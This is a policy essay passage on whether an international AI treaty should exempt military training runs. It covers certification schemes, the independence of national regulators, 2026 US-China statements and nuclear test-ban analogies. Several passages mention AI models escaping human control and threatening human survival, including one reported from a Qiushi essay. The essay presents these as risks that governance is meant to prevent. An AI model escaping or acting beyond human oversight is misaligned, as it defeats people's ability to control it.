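Robert Trager, Ben Harack and ten others set out the best-known civilian-only scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI projects. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that regulation met international standards.

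Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to get certified. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made using AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop selling specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. Both bans could be conditions of certification, so a country that still allowed this trade would risk losing its own certificate.

Trager and others borrow from the international bodies that deal with civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. For example, if American officials find that a country's aviation authority falls short of international standards, airlines from that country can't add new routes to the United States. This gives the airlines a reason to press their government for better oversight.

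The restriction to civilian AI fits this method of enforcement. Losing foreign customers would hurt a carmaker but not a code-breaking agency, which has no exports. A chip embargo would hurt the agency more, though a large country might already have enough chips or make its own.

A civilian-only treaty also has to define "civilian", and aviation law is an imperfect guide. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the aviation body, covers only civil aircraft and treats those in military, customs and police service as state aircraft, so an aircraft can change category when its use changes. Classifying by use doesn't work for a training run, because the danger may arise before anyone has used the model.

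Negotiators could instead define a military run by who does the training, but then a ministry could take over a company's project to exempt it. They could define it by who pays, but then a small defence grant might exempt a commercial model. The narrowest definition would exempt a run only if its result was exclusively for military use, similar to the wording in the EU AI Act. Few companies would give up their civilian customers to qualify. But the exemption would easily cover a government project to build superintelligence for the government's own use, which is what the drafters most want to stop.

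People can propose a civilian scheme without believing that military AI is safe. Trager and Harack, who had proposed one, later worked on the 2025 verification study that assumed a treaty might have to cover secret military uses.

### Regulators that answer to the government

Under a certification scheme, national regulators would do most of the daily work. ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, also depends on them. It calls for politically independent regulators that can stop training runs, permanently revoke licences and dissolve companies. A critic who examined the plan from the perspective of Chinese politics doubts that China could have such a regulator.

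The critic argues that Chinese regulators come under pressure from the central government, local governments and industry. They might enforce the treaty properly at first, then let a laboratory under-report one run and go easy on the next test. AI enforcement in China is already uneven and comes in campaigns that follow political priorities.

Local officials are another difficulty because they benefit from investment and may protect a successful local company. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

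The critic doesn't rule out a treaty with China, and suggests aiming for regulators that are competent and open rather than independent. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, whose regulators belong to ministries led by the Communist Party but work alongside international inspectors and have a good record. The critic also considers using the Party committees inside technology companies to enforce the rules.

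These remedies might work on a company or a provincial official, because the central government wants the rule enforced. They are much less promising for military training, where the central government may itself have ordered the violation. The Chinese army answers to the Central Military Commission, which President Xi Jinping chairs, not to the ministries that regulate AI. A regulator that refused the army a licence would be overruling its own leader. The nuclear model doesn't help either, because international inspectors don't check China's weapons programme.

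Other countries have a milder version of the same problem. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered America's independent regulatory agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review. The British regulator proposed by ControlAI would sit under a ministry. In any country, therefore, a national licence for the government's own training runs is weak evidence that the runs are safe. It could be worse than an open exemption if other governments mistook it for real control.

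Last, the critic worries that governments will comply only while it suits them. China would have less reason to obey a treaty once it could make enough chips to stop relying on foreign ones. Either China or the United States might then openly support a laboratory that mixes civilian and military work and gets around the rules. The other would do the same, and the treaty would collapse. *A Narrow Path* addresses this danger only in its second phase, after the first set of rules is in place. If the treaty covered only civilian work, a government could call such a laboratory military, and the treaty might collapse even though no one had broken it.

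### What governments said in 2026

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, but their comments on its military use concerned decisions in war, not the training of models. Before a September summit, Trump expected no new safeguards. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and said China did too. The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence," so the term doesn't refer only to the systems that the treaty drafters fear.

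The summit did produce two modest agreements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two presidents also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The channel might be useful if a model escaped, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from training one.

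Trump took a harder line at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bloomberg's account, in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), has Trump opposing "any form of robust regulation". The news agency AFP's version of the same sentence, in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), has "any form of globalist regulation". Someone who opposes only "globalist" rules might still accept a deal between two countries, but opposition to anything "robust" would rule out nearly every draft treaty. In both versions Trump also rejected anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

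At the same talks, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails". In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

The clearest statement on armed forces came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says the two leaders agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that they agreed AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed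 to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding goes beyond Xi's 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

An agreement on human decisions restricts how armed forces use AI, not how much computing power they use to train it. An army that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP to plan its campaigns would comply with the Shenzhen understanding if officers approved each major attack, but the training run would be a hundred times over MIRI's limit. A small image-recognition model that let drones attack without approval could violate the understanding, though training it might take only 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is below every numerical threshold in the drafts. Requiring human approval is also a poor protection against the danger that most of the drafts are meant to prevent,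 because an AI system that had escaped human control would act without approval.

A Chinese essay published three days before the Shenzhen meeting comes closer to the drafters' concern. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. 青原 (2026) treats military AI and loss of control as separate dangers. The military danger is that autonomous weapons and faster command systems could turn a computer's misjudgement into a wider war, with no clear rule on who is responsible for war crimes. According to 青原, the most advanced models are more alarming still because they already show signs of escaping human constraints and could come to threaten human survival.

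青原 calls for long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons but doesn't propose a limit on training, by armed forces or anyone else. The essay attributes the lack of progress on military AI to distrust between the major powers. It recommends that governments build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This reasoning is close to the case for leaving military training runs out of a first treaty.

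It is also unclear how far the essay represents Chinese policy. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Only two months earlier, China had dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

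| Statement in 2026 | Use of AI in war | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| White House on the September summit | No specific rule | No limit |
| *Qiushi* essay, 16 November | Dialogue on autonomous weapons | Warning about loss of control; no limit |
| Trump, 19 November | No specific rule | Rejects regulation in general |
| Trump, 20 November | "Joint guardrails", without details | "Joint guardrails", without details |
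| Bessent, 20 November | People involved in military decisions | No limit |

### Would the major powers join?

The usual argument for leaving armed forces out is that the major powers won't join otherwise, and there is some evidence for it. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, after the negotiators had excluded national defence. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines made no such exception, and the United States, Russia and China all stayed out.

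The same three countries did join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds armed forces and lets inspectors into military sites. The United States and Russia also inspected each other's nuclear bases for years. Major powers evidently do accept limits on their armed forces sometimes. These precedents are only partly reassuring, because chemical weapons had limited military value by the time governments banned them, and the nuclear treaties left both sides with large arsenals. By contrast, governments expect AI to become more useful to their armed forces, and MIRI's limit would stop them from training anything close to today's best models.

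Trump's remarks are a problem for both camps. They make a treaty that covers the US military look very unlikely for now. But he opposes any robust regulation, so he would presumably reject strict limits on American companies too, and exempting the Pentagon wouldn't be enough to win American support.

Exempting military training could also discourage governments from joining. American legislators would have to explain why they were stopping American companies while the Chinese army could keep training models, and Chinese officials would have the same difficulty over the Pentagon. Each side might also suspect that the other could more easily move civilian work into a military programme. A government that joined mainly to slow its rival would gain very little if the rival's armed forces could keep training.

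The need to protect secrets is a stronger reason for an exemption. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Lighter monitoring at sensitive sites would reduce the risk. Methods that give inspectors only a yes-or-no answer might also reduce it, but the best of them aren't ready for use with state secrets.

An exemption wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because someone would still have to check that an exempt data centre was doing military work. Inspectors would have to either rely on the government's word or look inside, which would expose some of the secrets the exemption was meant to protect.

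Governments could answer that their armed forces have their own safety rules. Some probably do, but outsiders have no good way to find out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey partly because military AI rules are often unpublished, so researchers can't tell whether a country has secret rules or none.

### A narrow treaty or a wide one

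Even people who think military runs are dangerous might prefer a narrow treaty that governments sign to a wide one that they don't. Whether they are right depends on how much likelier the narrow treaty is and how much less it would achieve. A wide treaty is the better aim if:

chance of adopting the wide treaty × share of the danger it removes > chance of adopting the narrow treaty × share of the danger it removes

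Suppose, for illustration, that a civilian-only treaty would remove half of the danger, and that the United States and China have a 30% chance of adopting it. Pursuing that treaty would then remove 15% of the danger on average. If a treaty that also covered military training would remove 90% of the danger, it would be the better one to pursue as long as its chance of adoption was above about 17%.

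The result changes if companies can move their projects into defence ministries. If this halved the narrow treaty's benefit, the narrow treaty would remove only 7.5% of the danger on average, and the wide treaty would need a chance of just over 8% to match it. The argument for a narrow treaty is therefore strongest when negotiators can stop companies from relabelling civilian projects as military. Anyone who shares MIRI's view that even one superintelligence would be too many has the least reason to accept it, because a treaty that leaves one large military programme running would then remove very little of the danger.

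The history of nuclear testing shows what a narrow treaty can achieve. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a complete ban. They failed largely because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In 1963 they instead banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal.

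Radioactive fallout declined sharply, so the narrow treaty did a lot of good, but it didn't stop the development of new weapons. About 1,500 of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, most of them after the treaty. Governments agreed on a complete ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it.

Supporters of a civilian-only AI treaty can fairly cite the drop in fallout after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a success for their approach. Fallout fell because the tests the treaty still allowed released most of their radioactivity underground. The comparison fails because a military exemption for AI would be similarly safe only if a dangerous model trained at a base stayed there, and it might not.
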